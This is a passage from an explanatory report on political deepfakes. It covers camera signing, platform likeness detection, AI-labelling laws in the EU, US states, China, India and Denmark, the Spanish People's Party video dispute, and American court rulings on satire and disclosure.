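The argument about volume is also weaker for political deepfakes than for AI content in general. If platforms label 65% of files that arrive with a mark and none of the others, a labelling rate of 33% among real deepfakes implies that only about half arrived with a readable mark. The true share may be lower, because posters added some of the labels themselves. This is a rough estimate from small samples, but it suggests that even if platforms read every mark, the labelling rate for such posts would rise only from about a third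 to about half. The unlabelled half would probably include many of the fakes most intended to be believed, since their makers have the strongest reason to avoid a label.

### Signing genuine footage

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has argued that platforms should concentrate on "fingerprinting real media" instead of pursuing AI content, according to *Dream machine* (2026). A camera can sign a photo or video as it records, and most major camera makers supported C2PA by late 2025. Honest photographers have a reason to cooperate that hoaxers lack, because they want people to believe them. A photographer who keeps the original file can also show it to a newsroom after a platform removes the provenance record from the public copy.

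But it will be a long time before anyone can treat unsigned footage as suspect. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that the absence of a record would be informative only if people attached records to genuine content as well as to AI content. Assuming that no fakes carry a camera's signature, the odds that an unsigned video is fake change as follows:

new odds = old odds ÷ (1 − share of genuine videos with a signature)

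A missing signature raises the odds that a video is fake by only about 5% if cameras sign 5% of genuine videos, but twentyfold if they sign 95%.

Early use has also exposed practical problems. Golaszewski and colleagues describe how the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved checking tool still marked the signature as valid, another marked it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. An image from a pilot run by Arizona's secretary of state passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although the file had not changed. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

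Signing at capture would help most with press photography and public events, where there are usually other witnesses anyway. It would help less with a single leaked recording, because the person who secretly made it may not want a record that could help identify the device.

### Likeness detection for candidates

YouTube's likeness-detection tool looks for a particular person's face and does not need a mark in the file, so in principle it can also find fakes made with open-weight models. In March 2026 YouTube opened the tool to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists (*Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*).

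*Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes YouTube's system for finding videos that use a participant's face. The participant provides a government ID and a short selfie video, from which YouTube computes a mathematical description of the face. Software compares each new upload with these descriptions once and does not search older videos. The participant reviews any matches and can ask YouTube to remove them, but YouTube may refuse, for example if the video is parody or satire. Labelling a video as AI-made doesn't entitle the uploader to use someone's face.

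In September 2026 YouTube added voice matching to its likeness detection to make the results more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*).

The tool protects only people who enrol, and only on YouTube, so it would not have found the fake Mark Carney announcement when it first appeared on TikTok. YouTube would not tell reporters who was in the pilot, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). It said ordinary creators had asked it to remove relatively few videos, because most matches were harmless or even good for their business. Candidates may well have a different experience, since their opponents have more reason to make damaging fakes. Without figures from the pilot, outsiders can't tell how many such fakes the tool catches.

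Since August 2026, participants have also been able to block a video completely by making a claim. This could stop a fake confession much faster than a label could, but a candidate might also try to block a genuine clip. The uploader can dispute the claim by arguing that the video is unaltered or satirical. How quickly YouTube settled the dispute would matter greatly in the last days of a campaign.

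## Labelling laws and how they have been applied

Labelling used to be mostly voluntary for AI companies and platforms. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has made parts of it compulsory, and more than 30 American states, China and India have their own rules. These rules differ on who must add the label, how visible it must be and what happens if it is missing. Europe's most prominent dispute so far concerns a party that labelled its video in type that was very easy to miss.

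### The duties in Article 50

The core idea of Article 50 is that people have a right to know when a machine made content that could pass for real (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*).

Toolmakers, which the Act calls providers, must add a machine-readable mark to synthetic audio, images, video and text. The mark must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and toolmakers can take account of cost and the state of the art. A watermark that fails after cropping therefore does not automatically break the law. A regulator would probably have to show that the company could have used a sturdier one at reasonable cost. Tools that only help with standard editing, or that don't substantially alter the user's input, are exempt.

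People who use the tools professionally, whom the Act calls deployers, must disclose "in a clear and distinguishable manner" that a deepfake is artificial. They must do this by the time a viewer first sees or hears the content, so a notice in the closing credits would come too late. The rule does not cover private persons. A party that reposts a volunteer's deepfake may also escape it, because the party did not use the AI tool itself.

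The duty is lighter when the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The publisher must still disclose the AI content, but in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. A comedy programme with a deepfake of a minister could presumably show a notice at the start of the sketch instead of a banner throughout.

The disclosure duty has applied to all deployers since 2 August, but toolmakers had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty for products already on the market. The two Luma files that carried no machine-readable mark in the September audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues may therefore have been lawful when the researchers made them.

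Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice have a recognised way to show how they comply, while others must find their own. The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets Article 50, but only courts can give a binding interpretation. In July, Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported experts' warnings that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine enforcement. Indicator had already found an example in March, when platforms missed AI content because they could not read another company's tags.

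Breaches can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The percentage gives a higher figure only when turnover is above €500 million, so the maximum fine for a political party is €15 million. National authorities are responsible for enforcing the disclosure duty against a party.

### The Spanish People's Party video

On 21 October 2026, less than six weeks before Spain's general election, the conservative People's Party posted a video with AI likenesses and cloned voices of people linked to the governing Socialists. According to Bot Mutiny's *Spain's People's Party Posts AI Deepfake Ad of Socialist-Linked Figures* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the fakes seemed to admit to acts such as taking kickbacks. A fake Begoña Gómez, the wife of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, said she got a university post because of her husband's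 job. A fake José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, a former prime minister, talked about hiding jewellery in a safe. Both lines alluded to investigations in which the real Gómez and Zapatero have denied wrongdoing.

The video had nearly 2 million views within two days. By 28 October it had 1,383,910 on X alone, according to Token Runner's *The Small Print* (2026), and press reports had put it above 500,000 on Instagram and 200,000 on TikTok. These figures count plays rather than individual viewers, but they show how much further a deepfake can spread when a major party posts it than when it comes from small accounts like those that posted most of the AI images in Canada's 2025 election.

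The video carried the words "Contenido generado con IA" ("content generated with AI") in semi-transparent type at the bottom. Token Runner measured the capital letters at about 1.1% of the frame's height and the full line at about 1.6%. If a phone shows the video 14 centimetres tall, the capitals are about 1.5 millimetres high, roughly the same as in 6-point print. The notice disappeared after 46.5 seconds, when the final card came up.

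Óscar López, the minister for digital transformation, said that people unused to AI could very easily confuse the video with reality. Borja Sémper, for the People's Party, replied that it would be a problem if the party had intended people to believe the video, but that everyone could see it was meant to expose Socialist hypocrisy. The party also claimed a right to satire, according to El Español's *Si cobrar mordidas es de zurdos, soy zurdo* (2026).

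### Complaints and rulings in Spain

Leire Díez, a former Socialist party member whose double in the video claimed to have hired thugs to act against a judge, filed the first complaint within two days. She accused the People's Party (PP) of falsely attributing crimes to her, attacking her moral integrity and stealing her digital identity, according to the journalist Sánchez (2026) in *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por el vídeo manipulado*. On 27 October the Audiencia Nacional, a national court, rejected a related complaint because the court lacked jurisdiction. The next day the prime minister confirmed that Gómez had also filed a complaint (Cruz Martín (2026), in *Sánchez confirma que Begoña Gómez ha denunciado al PP por el vídeo*).

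The Socialists complained to the Central Electoral Board, which supervises Spanish elections, and lost on 19 November, ten days before the vote. Reports differ on whether the Board dismissed the complaint (El Español's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra el PP*, 2026) or refused to admit it (El Plural's *La JEC abre expediente a Tellado, rechaza el recurso del PSOE*, 2026). If El Plural is right, the Board did not consider the complaint's substance, as it normally would before a dismissal, so its decision does not imply that it approved the video.

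A civil court in Madrid summoned the People's Party to a conciliation hearing, a formal attempt to settle Díez's dispute, according to Crónica Central's *Un juzgado cita al PP a conciliación por un vídeo de IA* (2026).

On 3 December, four days after the election, a judge rejected Begoña Gómez's complaint against the PP. *Revés judicial a Begoña Gómez* (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026) names the judge as María de Torres. She found neither harassment nor humiliation, and held that the videos were not a criminal offence of any kind (Público, *Una jueza rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez al PP*, 2026). She ruled out harassment partly because Gómez had taken part in the Socialist campaign, which in her view showed that Gómez's life had not changed at all (Pozas, *El juzgado rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP*, 2026). She also considered the video protected political criticism (Barrionuevo,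 *El juzgado inadmite la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP*, 2026).

The reasoning about harassment depends on what Gómez did after the video appeared. It would not necessarily defeat a claim by someone who stayed out of the campaign, or who, like Díez, complained about something other than harassment.

### Whether the tiny notice was enough

Neither the judge nor the Electoral Board decided whether the notice complied with Article 50. The judge's reported reasons concern harassment, humiliation and free speech. A video can be lawful on all three counts and still be inadequately labelled, because a breach of Article 50 is an administrative offence that requires neither a victim nor harassment. The Board's job is to apply electoral law.

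A regulator would first have to decide whether the video could falsely appear authentic, as the Act's definition of a deepfake requires. If the regulator accepted Sémper's argument that everyone could see through it, the party would not have needed a label. López's argument supports the opposite conclusion. The video imitated the faces and voices of real people, and a viewer might easily find these convincing while laughing at the absurdly frank confessions. Someone who saw only a few seconds might not realise it was a joke.

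If it was a deepfake, the party would presumably rely on the lighter rule for satire, which lets publishers choose how to disclose so that the notice doesn't spoil the joke. The rule is harder to read as allowing a notice that viewers cannot see, because satirical works must also meet the requirement to be clear and distinguishable. An opaque line of ordinary size for the first five seconds would not have spoiled the joke. The notice probably did not meet the Act's requirements as worded.

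Spanish lawyers were more sympathetic to the party, although accounts of their views differ. Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian's report that most of the nine experts consulted by the newspaper El País thought the video was not illegal, given its label and satirical tone. Token Runner reports that more than half a dozen lawyers agreed that satire has wide protection, but that El País did not say the video was "not illegal". In the Guardian's account, the label was part of what made the video lawful, so its legibility matters.

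The question is partly factual, and an inexpensive experiment could answer that part. Researchers could show the video once, at phone size, to people who had not seen it, and ask whether it carried any notice. Some participants in experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues at first overlooked ordinary labels, so many viewers would probably miss a semi-transparent one.

Enforcement was another difficulty. In late October the political commentator Guadián (2026) observed that Spanish legislation had not yet settled who would supervise and who would impose penalties. Spain has an AI supervision agency, but it is attached to the ministry that López ran. López had called the video a "colossal lie", so if the agency had fined the main opposition party during the campaign, the fine would have looked partisan however sound the reasoning. If the People's Party forms the next government, the agency will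 answer to the party whose video is in question. A regulator independent of ministers would avoid both problems.

A larger label would not have resolved Díez's complaint either, because a party's advertisement would still have used her face and voice without her permission.

### Disclaimers, bans and likeness rights in American states

The United States has no federal rule on AI in political ads. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed at least one law that applies to political ads that use AI, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein. The guide sorts these laws into three groups.

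| Type of law | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Requires a clear visual or audio notice on ads with deepfakes | New Mexico, Mississippi |
| Ban | Forbids realistic impersonation intended to deceive voters | Maryland, Texas |
| Likeness right | Lets people sue over AI depictions they did not permit | Montana, Virginia |

Disclaimer laws are the most common. Colorado and Washington also require a tag in the file's metadata. Social media platforms usually strip such data, so the tag may do little for viewers there.

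Who can enforce the law also varies. In most states, a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for or sponsored the ad to have it removed. California lets anyone sue, while in Maryland only the state can act. Penalties range from small fines to prison. Most laws exempt satire and parody, and courts have overturned California's and Hawaii's laws because they did not.

An intent requirement, like the one in the bans, makes a law narrower but harder to apply. Sémper's defence would suit such a requirement well, because a party can nearly always say that it meant to ridicule, not deceive. A disclaimer law avoids arguments about motive but has to define which images need a notice.

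### The Oregon investigation

Oregon's disclaimer law shows how difficult that definition can be. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) reports that the legislature passed the law in 2024 with large majorities from both parties, and that it was not tested until 2026. The test came from Jonathan Lockwood, who sought the Republican nomination for Democrat Janelle Bynum's seat in Congress.

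Lockwood posted AI videos without labelling them. In one, Bynum handed a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room. In another, she and Governor Tina Kotek terrorised children in what looked like a Satanic ritual. Kotek's eyes glowed red, Bynum had claws, and a statue of a winged goat bled from the mouth. The second video had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by 8 July, and commenters quickly pointed out that it was made with AI.

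Mary Doyle, a Democratic candidate in another district, asked for an investigation on 15 May, and Oregon's secretary of state opened one. Lockwood lost the primary later that month. The investigation was still open on 9 July. If officials decide he broke the law, they can take him to court, where a judge could fine him up to $10,000.

VanderHart reports that the law requires a label when a reasonable person would take the depiction to be "of a real individual in appearance, speech or conduct" and what it shows never took place. This can be read in at least two ways. If a reasonable person has to believe that the scene took place, Lockwood needed no label, because nobody would believe that of the ritual video. If the scene has to be invented but a reasonable person only has to recognise a real individual in it, he did need one, because Bynum is recognisable and never did those things.

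The second reading fits the grammar at least as well, but it would require labels on every AI caricature. Keeping the law reasonable would then depend mostly on the exemption for satire and parody. Lockwood has invoked that exemption, denies breaking the law and calls the law unconstitutional. The first reading fits legislators' apparent fear that voters would mistake a fabrication for a recording. VanderHart suggests that the outcome may depend on whether Lockwood's videos are the kind of AI use that legislators had in mind.

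Oregon's other open case involves a candidate for county commissioner who may have used AI images of herself in campaign material. Unlike in Lockwood's case, the images are presumably plausible, so a label would tell voters something they might not guess, but no opponent is falsely accused.

Even a successful prosecution might not deter a well-funded campaign. The maximum fine is about 1.6% of what advertisers spent on the average AI ad in the Wesleyan Media Project's October tally. Complaints can also move slowly. Lockwood's reached the state only days before the primary, and two months later officials had not decided whether to go to court. A candidate's right to seek a quick court order probably matters more than the size of the fine, at least for candidates who can afford a lawyer.

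### Platform duties in China and India

Under Article 50, a platform that only hosts a deepfake need not label it. China and India place much of the burden on platforms.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Toolmakers must add a hidden label to the file's metadata identifying the service that produced it, and a visible or audible label where the content could mislead people. People who post AI content must declare it. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide the labels.

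Platforms then have to check what users upload, and the wording of their label depends on the evidence:

- If the metadata show that AI made the content, the platform labels it as AI-generated.
- If the metadata are missing but the user declares the use of AI, the platform says the content may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected.

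This graded wording is a sensible feature that the EU rules lack. It lets a platform tell users how sure it is that a label is correct, which should reduce the harm when a genuine recording is labelled by mistake. It can also be applied to files from tools that leave no mark, although how well this works depends on the detection software.

China's accompanying national standard also requires text labels on video to be at least 5% as tall as the frame's shorter side. The Spanish video was 768 pixels wide and 1,344 tall, so it would have needed letters about 38 pixels high. Token Runner measured the capitals at about 15 pixels high and the whole line at about 22. A fixed size leaves regulators much less to dispute than the phrase "clear and distinguishable", but a large label can still be faint, and a rule written for phones may not suit televisions.

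A toolmaker can supply content without a visible label if the user requests it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the company keeps a record for at least six months. This serves film studios, but the record also lets the state find out who asked for unlabelled content. In a country that punishes political dissent, tracing synthetic content to its source could expose satirists as easily as fraudsters.

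India amended its rules for online services on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. They cover synthetic audio and visual content that shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take for genuine. Services that let users make such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the upload if it is synthetic.

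An earlier draft of India's rules would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of an audio recording. The government dropped this requirement from the final rules, which require only that the label be prominent. India therefore has the same difficulty as the EU in deciding when a label is too small.

The Indian rules set much shorter deadlines. A platform must remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or official government notice, down from 36 hours. It must remove intimate images, including fakes, within two hours of a complaint from the person shown, compared with 48 hours under the American Take It Down Act. A platform that fails to comply can lose its legal protection against liability for what its users post.

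A three-hour takedown deadline would stop a faked confession on the eve of a vote far sooner than any fact-check. It also gives platforms a stronger incentive to remove too much than the one critics see in the Take It Down Act, and the government that sends the notice may be run by the party mocked in the video.

The deadline, however, runs from the removal order, not the upload, so how quickly a video comes down depends on the authorities as well as the platform. In Spain, the Electoral Board took until 19 November to rule on a video posted on 21 October, and then rejected the complaint. A three-hour removal rule would have changed nothing there, because no authority ordered a removal.

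### Denmark's likeness right

In 2025 the Danish government proposed an approach that does not depend on labels. It would amend copyright law so that people could object to realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice that others had published without their consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. The draft released for consultation in July 2025 had a planned start date of 31 March 2026.

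Under the draft, a label is no defence for a realistic imitation that the person did not agree to. Someone in Díez's position could demand removal without proving harassment or showing that viewers had believed the confession. The proposal also covers people who are not famous, such as the Canadian influencers whose faces a TikTok network used. Laws in Montana and Virginia work on a similar principle.

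The draft makes an exception for caricature, satire, parody and criticism of those in power, so it would not settle the Spanish dispute. The People's Party would claim the exception, and a court would have to decide whether an imitation realistic enough to fall under the law could still be satire. Spain's 1982 law on honour, privacy and image likewise protects a person's image but allows caricatures of public figures. With a likeness right, the parties would at least be arguing about what was done to the person instead of the size of the label's type.

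A likeness right also has drawbacks that a labelling rule doesn't. As with the DEFIANCE Act, the person shown has to identify someone to act against. A politician could threaten legal action to suppress an accurate AI reconstruction of a real, embarrassing event. The right also protects nobody when the fake shows an invented soldier or a crowd that never gathered. Labels are better suited to those cases, because the main harm is to viewers.

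The table compares the rules outside the United States.

| Place | Who must act | How visible the notice must be | How fast content must come down |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Toolmakers mark, professional users label | Clear and distinguishable at first exposure | No removal duty |
| China | Toolmakers, platforms and users | Text at least 5% of a video's shorter side | No deadline in the labelling measures |
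| India | Services that make or host synthetic content, and users of large networks | Prominent, with no fixed size | Three hours after an order, two for intimate images |
| Denmark (2025 draft) | The person shown makes the demand | No labelling duty | No fixed deadline |

### Evidence on compliance

A legal duty is not evidence that anyone obeys it, and the figures that look like compliance rates mostly measure something else.

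In the EU, toolmakers seem to be marking their output fairly well, since 15 of the 17 test files in the September audit carried a machine-readable mark. But Indicator had found improvements in platform labelling by March, before Article 50 applied, so the law can't account for all of the progress. The companies may have acted early because they knew the law was coming, or because users and the press pressured them.

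The evidence on people who publish deepfakes is much weaker. About two-thirds of the real deepfakes in the same audit had no AI label, but this does not mean that two-thirds broke EU law, because some of the makers were probably private individuals or lived outside Europe. Platforms also added some of the labels, so those labels don't show whether the publisher complied. Calculating a compliance rate would require knowing who made each video and in what capacity, which is often impossible to tell from a post.

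The American figure has a similar flaw. The Wesleyan Media Project found a disclaimer on 27% of AI political ads, but some ads ran in states without a disclaimer law, and others may have shown nothing that the law covers. Compliance would be 27% if every ad needed a disclaimer, but about 68% if only 40 of every 100 ads needed one and all 27 disclaimers were on those ads.

Complaints are an incomplete record of unlabelled deepfakes, because they mostly come from people with a reason to look for them. The Socialists complained about their opponents' video, Gómez and Díez about their own likenesses, and Doyle about a candidate from the other party. An unlabelled deepfake is much less likely to be reported to a regulator if it flatters the candidate it promotes, or uses the face of someone who never sees it. Officials could learn more by checking a random sample of each party's ads during a campaign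 and asking the advertisers how they made them. This would also find AI-generated scenes that look too ordinary for anyone to question.

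## Satire in disputed videos and court rulings

Most American state laws on AI in political ads exempt satire, and the EU allows satirists a less intrusive notice. Spain's People's Party and Jonathan Lockwood in Oregon both called their videos satire. An exemption works only if someone can tell satire from fabrication, which realistic AI video makes harder. American courts have begun to address this, and two of the main cases arose from the same parody of Kamala Harris.

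### From caricature to invented quotations

Some AI videos are plainly cartoons. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) describes the cartoonish ads for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as closer to memes than to deepfakes. The Texas Tribune found a similar video on the Facebook page of Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman. In it, a baby Crockett accuses a baby Donald Trump of rigging Texas elections. A viewer might believe the accusation but would not think the scene took place.

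President Trump has posted videos of opponents that combine caricature with a realistic voice. In one from September 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, seemed to say that nobody liked Democrats any more. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, stood beside him with a sombrero and a cartoon moustache. Vice President JD Vance defended the video as a joke. The sombrero made the mockery obvious, but the fake Schumer also said that Democrats wanted to win votes by giving illegal immigrants free health care. Republicans were seriously making much the same accusation at the time, so a viewer could recognise the mockery and still believe the statement was roughly true.

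An AI ad from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity shows a lifelike James Talarico in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*, singing new words to "My Favorite Things", including "changing the gender of all your offspring". Hardly anyone would think he really sang this, but some viewers could conclude that he wants children to have gender surgery. Talarico had said in an interview that month that he opposes such surgery for minors (Tuquero, 2026, *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*). The ad was one of six AI ads about him, which together appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times. The group did not answer Tuquero's questions.

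In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI ad by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor. They said it lacked the label required on "materially deceptive" ads, and Blakeman replied that it was satire.

Ads that use a politician's real words are harder to classify. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, published a video of a synthetic Talarico reading out old social media posts that the real Talarico had written. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes the synthetic version adding "So true" after a post about radicalised white men. A viewer could easily conclude that Talarico still stood by the posts. The committee's spokeswoman said Democrats were panicking at hearing "James Talarico's own words", and did not call the ad satire.

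That defence is weaker for an ad that Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, released around the start of September. According to Walker, it combined Talarico's real remarks about biological sex, God and Christianity, sometimes out of context, and changed some of the wording. Viewers therefore could not tell which sentences Talarico had spoken. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought Paxton would have done better to rely on the real quotations alone.

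In Georgia, the campaign of the Republican congressman Mike Collins made a deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff with an invented quotation. In the video, Ossoff appears to say that he voted to keep the government shut down and has only ever seen a farm on Instagram. Collins's spokesperson defended the video as a new tactic for getting past "lopsided legacy media coverage".

The notices on AI ads in Texas had little in common:

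| Ad | Notice |
|---|---|
| Paxton's video of his primary opponent John Cornyn dancing with Crockett | Small print at the end, calling the AI content satire |
| A state House candidate's video with a fake Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping | A narrator calls it a parody at the very end |
| The Republican committee's Talarico ad | "AI-generated" in small type in a corner |
| Crockett's baby video | YouTube's notice of altered or synthetic content |
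| Cornyn's video mocking another primary opponent, Wesley Hunt | None |

People who stop watching early miss a notice at the end. Texas law required none of these notices, because a disclosure bill had passed the state House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate. The state's ban on political deepfakes applies only in the last 30 days before an election.

### The test in Hustler v. Falwell

The main American precedent on political parody dates from 1988 and concerns a fake liqueur ad that the magazine *Hustler* printed in November 1983. In the ad, Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, seemed to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom of the page read "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously".

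Falwell sued. A jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the ad as describing actual facts, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award without dissent. It held that a public figure cannot win damages for such a parody without proving that it contains a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The justices refused to make an exception for "outrageous" material, because jurors could then punish jokes simply for being in bad taste.

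For a deepfake of a politician, this leads to three questions:

1. Could a reasonable person take the video as stating facts about the politician?
2. Are those facts false?
3. Did the maker know that they were false, or not care?

In disputes over ordinary news stories, the third question is often the hardest for a politician to win. The maker of a deepfake nearly always knows that the politician never said the words, although a satirist can reply that nobody was supposed to take them literally. Deepfake disputes therefore depend much more on the first question.

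That question was easy in Falwell's case because the ad was absurd and appeared in a magazine known for crude humour. An AI video reproduces the face and voice that people normally use to judge whether somebody said something, so the joke has to be apparent from the content alone. Content can be a poor guide to whether something is a joke. The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical website, has told a court that readers mistook some of its articles for real news and that some of its joke headlines later came true.

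The Supreme Court praised cartoonists for achieving effects that "could not have been obtained by the photographer or the portrait artist". A cartoon of Franklin Roosevelt's jaw is obviously an opinion of him, whereas a realistic deepfake looks like a photograph.

The test is also hard to apply because a video can make two factual claims at once: that the event happened, and whatever the joke implies about the politician. The Talarico song makes only the second, by exaggerating his views. Exaggerating an opponent's policies, even unfairly, is ordinary political argument, and a court would find it much harder to treat as a false statement of fact than the quotation invented for Ossoff.

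### The Harris parody and California's label rule

Christopher Kohls, a commentator who posts as "Mr Reagan", published the video "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on 26 July 2024, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024). In it, an AI imitation of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and said she had learned from "the ultimate deep state puppet". Kohls had about 80,000 followers on X. Elon Musk shared the video there the same day without saying it was a parody, and his post drew more than 100 million views.

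Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal". On 17 September he signed two laws. AB 2839 targeted people who distribute deceptive AI content about elections, and AB 2655 targeted the large platforms that host it. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

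AB 2839 applied in the 120 days before an election. It covered realistic fakes that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and anyone who received one could sue. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a notice that stayed on screen throughout the video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text.

The size rule sounds modest, but simple arithmetic shows why it was not. The required sentence, "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", has 64 characters with spaces. Suppose that the video is widescreen, that letters take up about half as much width as height, and that line spacing adds a fifth:

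share of screen = number of lines × letter height × 1.2

If the largest caption is a tenth of the frame's height, about 35 characters fit on a line, so the notice needs two lines and covers 24% of the screen. Doubling the caption to a fifth of the frame's height leaves room for only 17 characters per line, so the notice needs four lines and covers 96%. At China's minimum of 5%, the notice would take one line and cover about 6% of the screen.

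### The rulings of 2024 and 2025

Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024 while the case continued, calling most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". Because the law restricted political speech according to its content, it had to pass strict scrutiny, so the state had to show that it served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. Mendez thought that people could answer a misleading video with more speech, and that politicians could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. The notice the law required would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video.

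The judge wrote that a narrow enough labelling requirement could be constitutional. He left in force a rule requiring audio recordings to carry a spoken notice at the beginning and end, and every two minutes in between.

His final ruling was less favourable to labels. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), issued on 29 August by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, he held that even a law that only requires disclosure must pass strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. He wrote that a mandatory notice on parody "would kill the joke". This time he also struck down the audio rule.

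Mendez accepted that deepfakes can harm elections. California had cited robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote. But he found several faults in the law besides the notice. It punished deepfakes that might hurt a candidate but not flattering ones, it let almost anybody sue, and it was vague. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris parody, the lawyer took no position, even though the legislature had acted in response to that video.

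California asked the judge to keep the notice requirement and remove only its size rule. He refused, because what remained would have required a label on jokes but not on fakes made to deceive. He therefore did not decide whether a state could require a small label on every realistic political deepfake. His order protects only the plaintiffs: Kohls, The Babylon Bee and the blogger Kelly Chang Rickert.

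Mendez struck down AB 2655 for a different reason. The Washington Times (2025) reports that, in a challenge brought by the platforms X and Rumble, he found that the law violated Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. This ground has little to do with satire, because it would equally protect a platform that hosted a malicious fake.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025. The appeal concerns AB 2655, according to the Liberty Justice Center's *Rob Bonta Vows to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real* (2026). The challengers now argue that the law violates the First Amendment as well as Section 230. Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. That month, two free-speech groups supported the challengers in FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for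 Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026).

### A labelled original and an unlabelled copy in Minnesota

Kohls also sued in Minnesota, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reshared Musk's post. Minnesota's law makes it a crime to share a deepfake shortly before an election without the consent of the person shown, if the aim is to injure a candidate or influence the result. A candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office. The law has no exemption for parody, but it covers only content so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it.

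The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled on Minnesota's election deepfake law on 9 February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. The court held that Kohls could not challenge the law because he had labelled his video a parody and disclosed the digital editing, so it was not a deepfake under the law. Franson could sue because she had shared the same video without a label, which the law arguably covered. But she had waited 16 months to do so, and the court refused to suspend the law for her. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

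The same video can therefore be lawful on its maker's channel and arguably criminal on the account of someone who shares it. This distinction fits how the Harris parody spread, since the unlabelled copy was the most likely to mislead. It also puts the legal risk on people who may assume their followers already know the joke. The judges did not say how visible a label must be, so a notice as faint as the one on the Spanish video would raise the same dispute in Minnesota.

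To challenge a law before anyone enforces it, satirists have to show that it might apply to them, so they argue that their jokes could fool a reasonable person. The states have to reply that the jokes are too obvious for the law to cover. In California, Mendez agreed with the satirists, partly because ordinary viewers had mistaken their videos for real. The state had also said earlier that a voter could have thought the Harris video was genuine.

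One of Minnesota's expert witnesses argued in a declaration that free speech was not enough to counteract deepfakes. The declaration cited a journal article invented by ChatGPT, and the trial judge struck out the declaration, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

The Eighth Circuit later refused to rehear the case, and the lower court has put it on hold for possible coordination with a separate challenge by X. In December 2025 a judge rejected X's argument that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law but had not yet ruled on the company's free-speech argument, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Minnesota can enforce the law in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

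### Hawaii's law and the risk of harm

Hawaii's Act 191 applied from February of each election year until the general election. It banned distributing realistic fakes "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's chances or changing how people vote. As in California, distributors could avoid liability by including a notice in text as large as the largest text in the video.

The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics, challenged the law. O'Brien wanted to share an AI image of the state's governor, Josh Green, holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". Another planned image showed Trump endorsing Green, a Democrat. O'Brien hoped that her posts would turn voters against Green. The sign is an obvious joke, but the endorsement is less obviously one, and some voters might have believed it and voted differently as a result.

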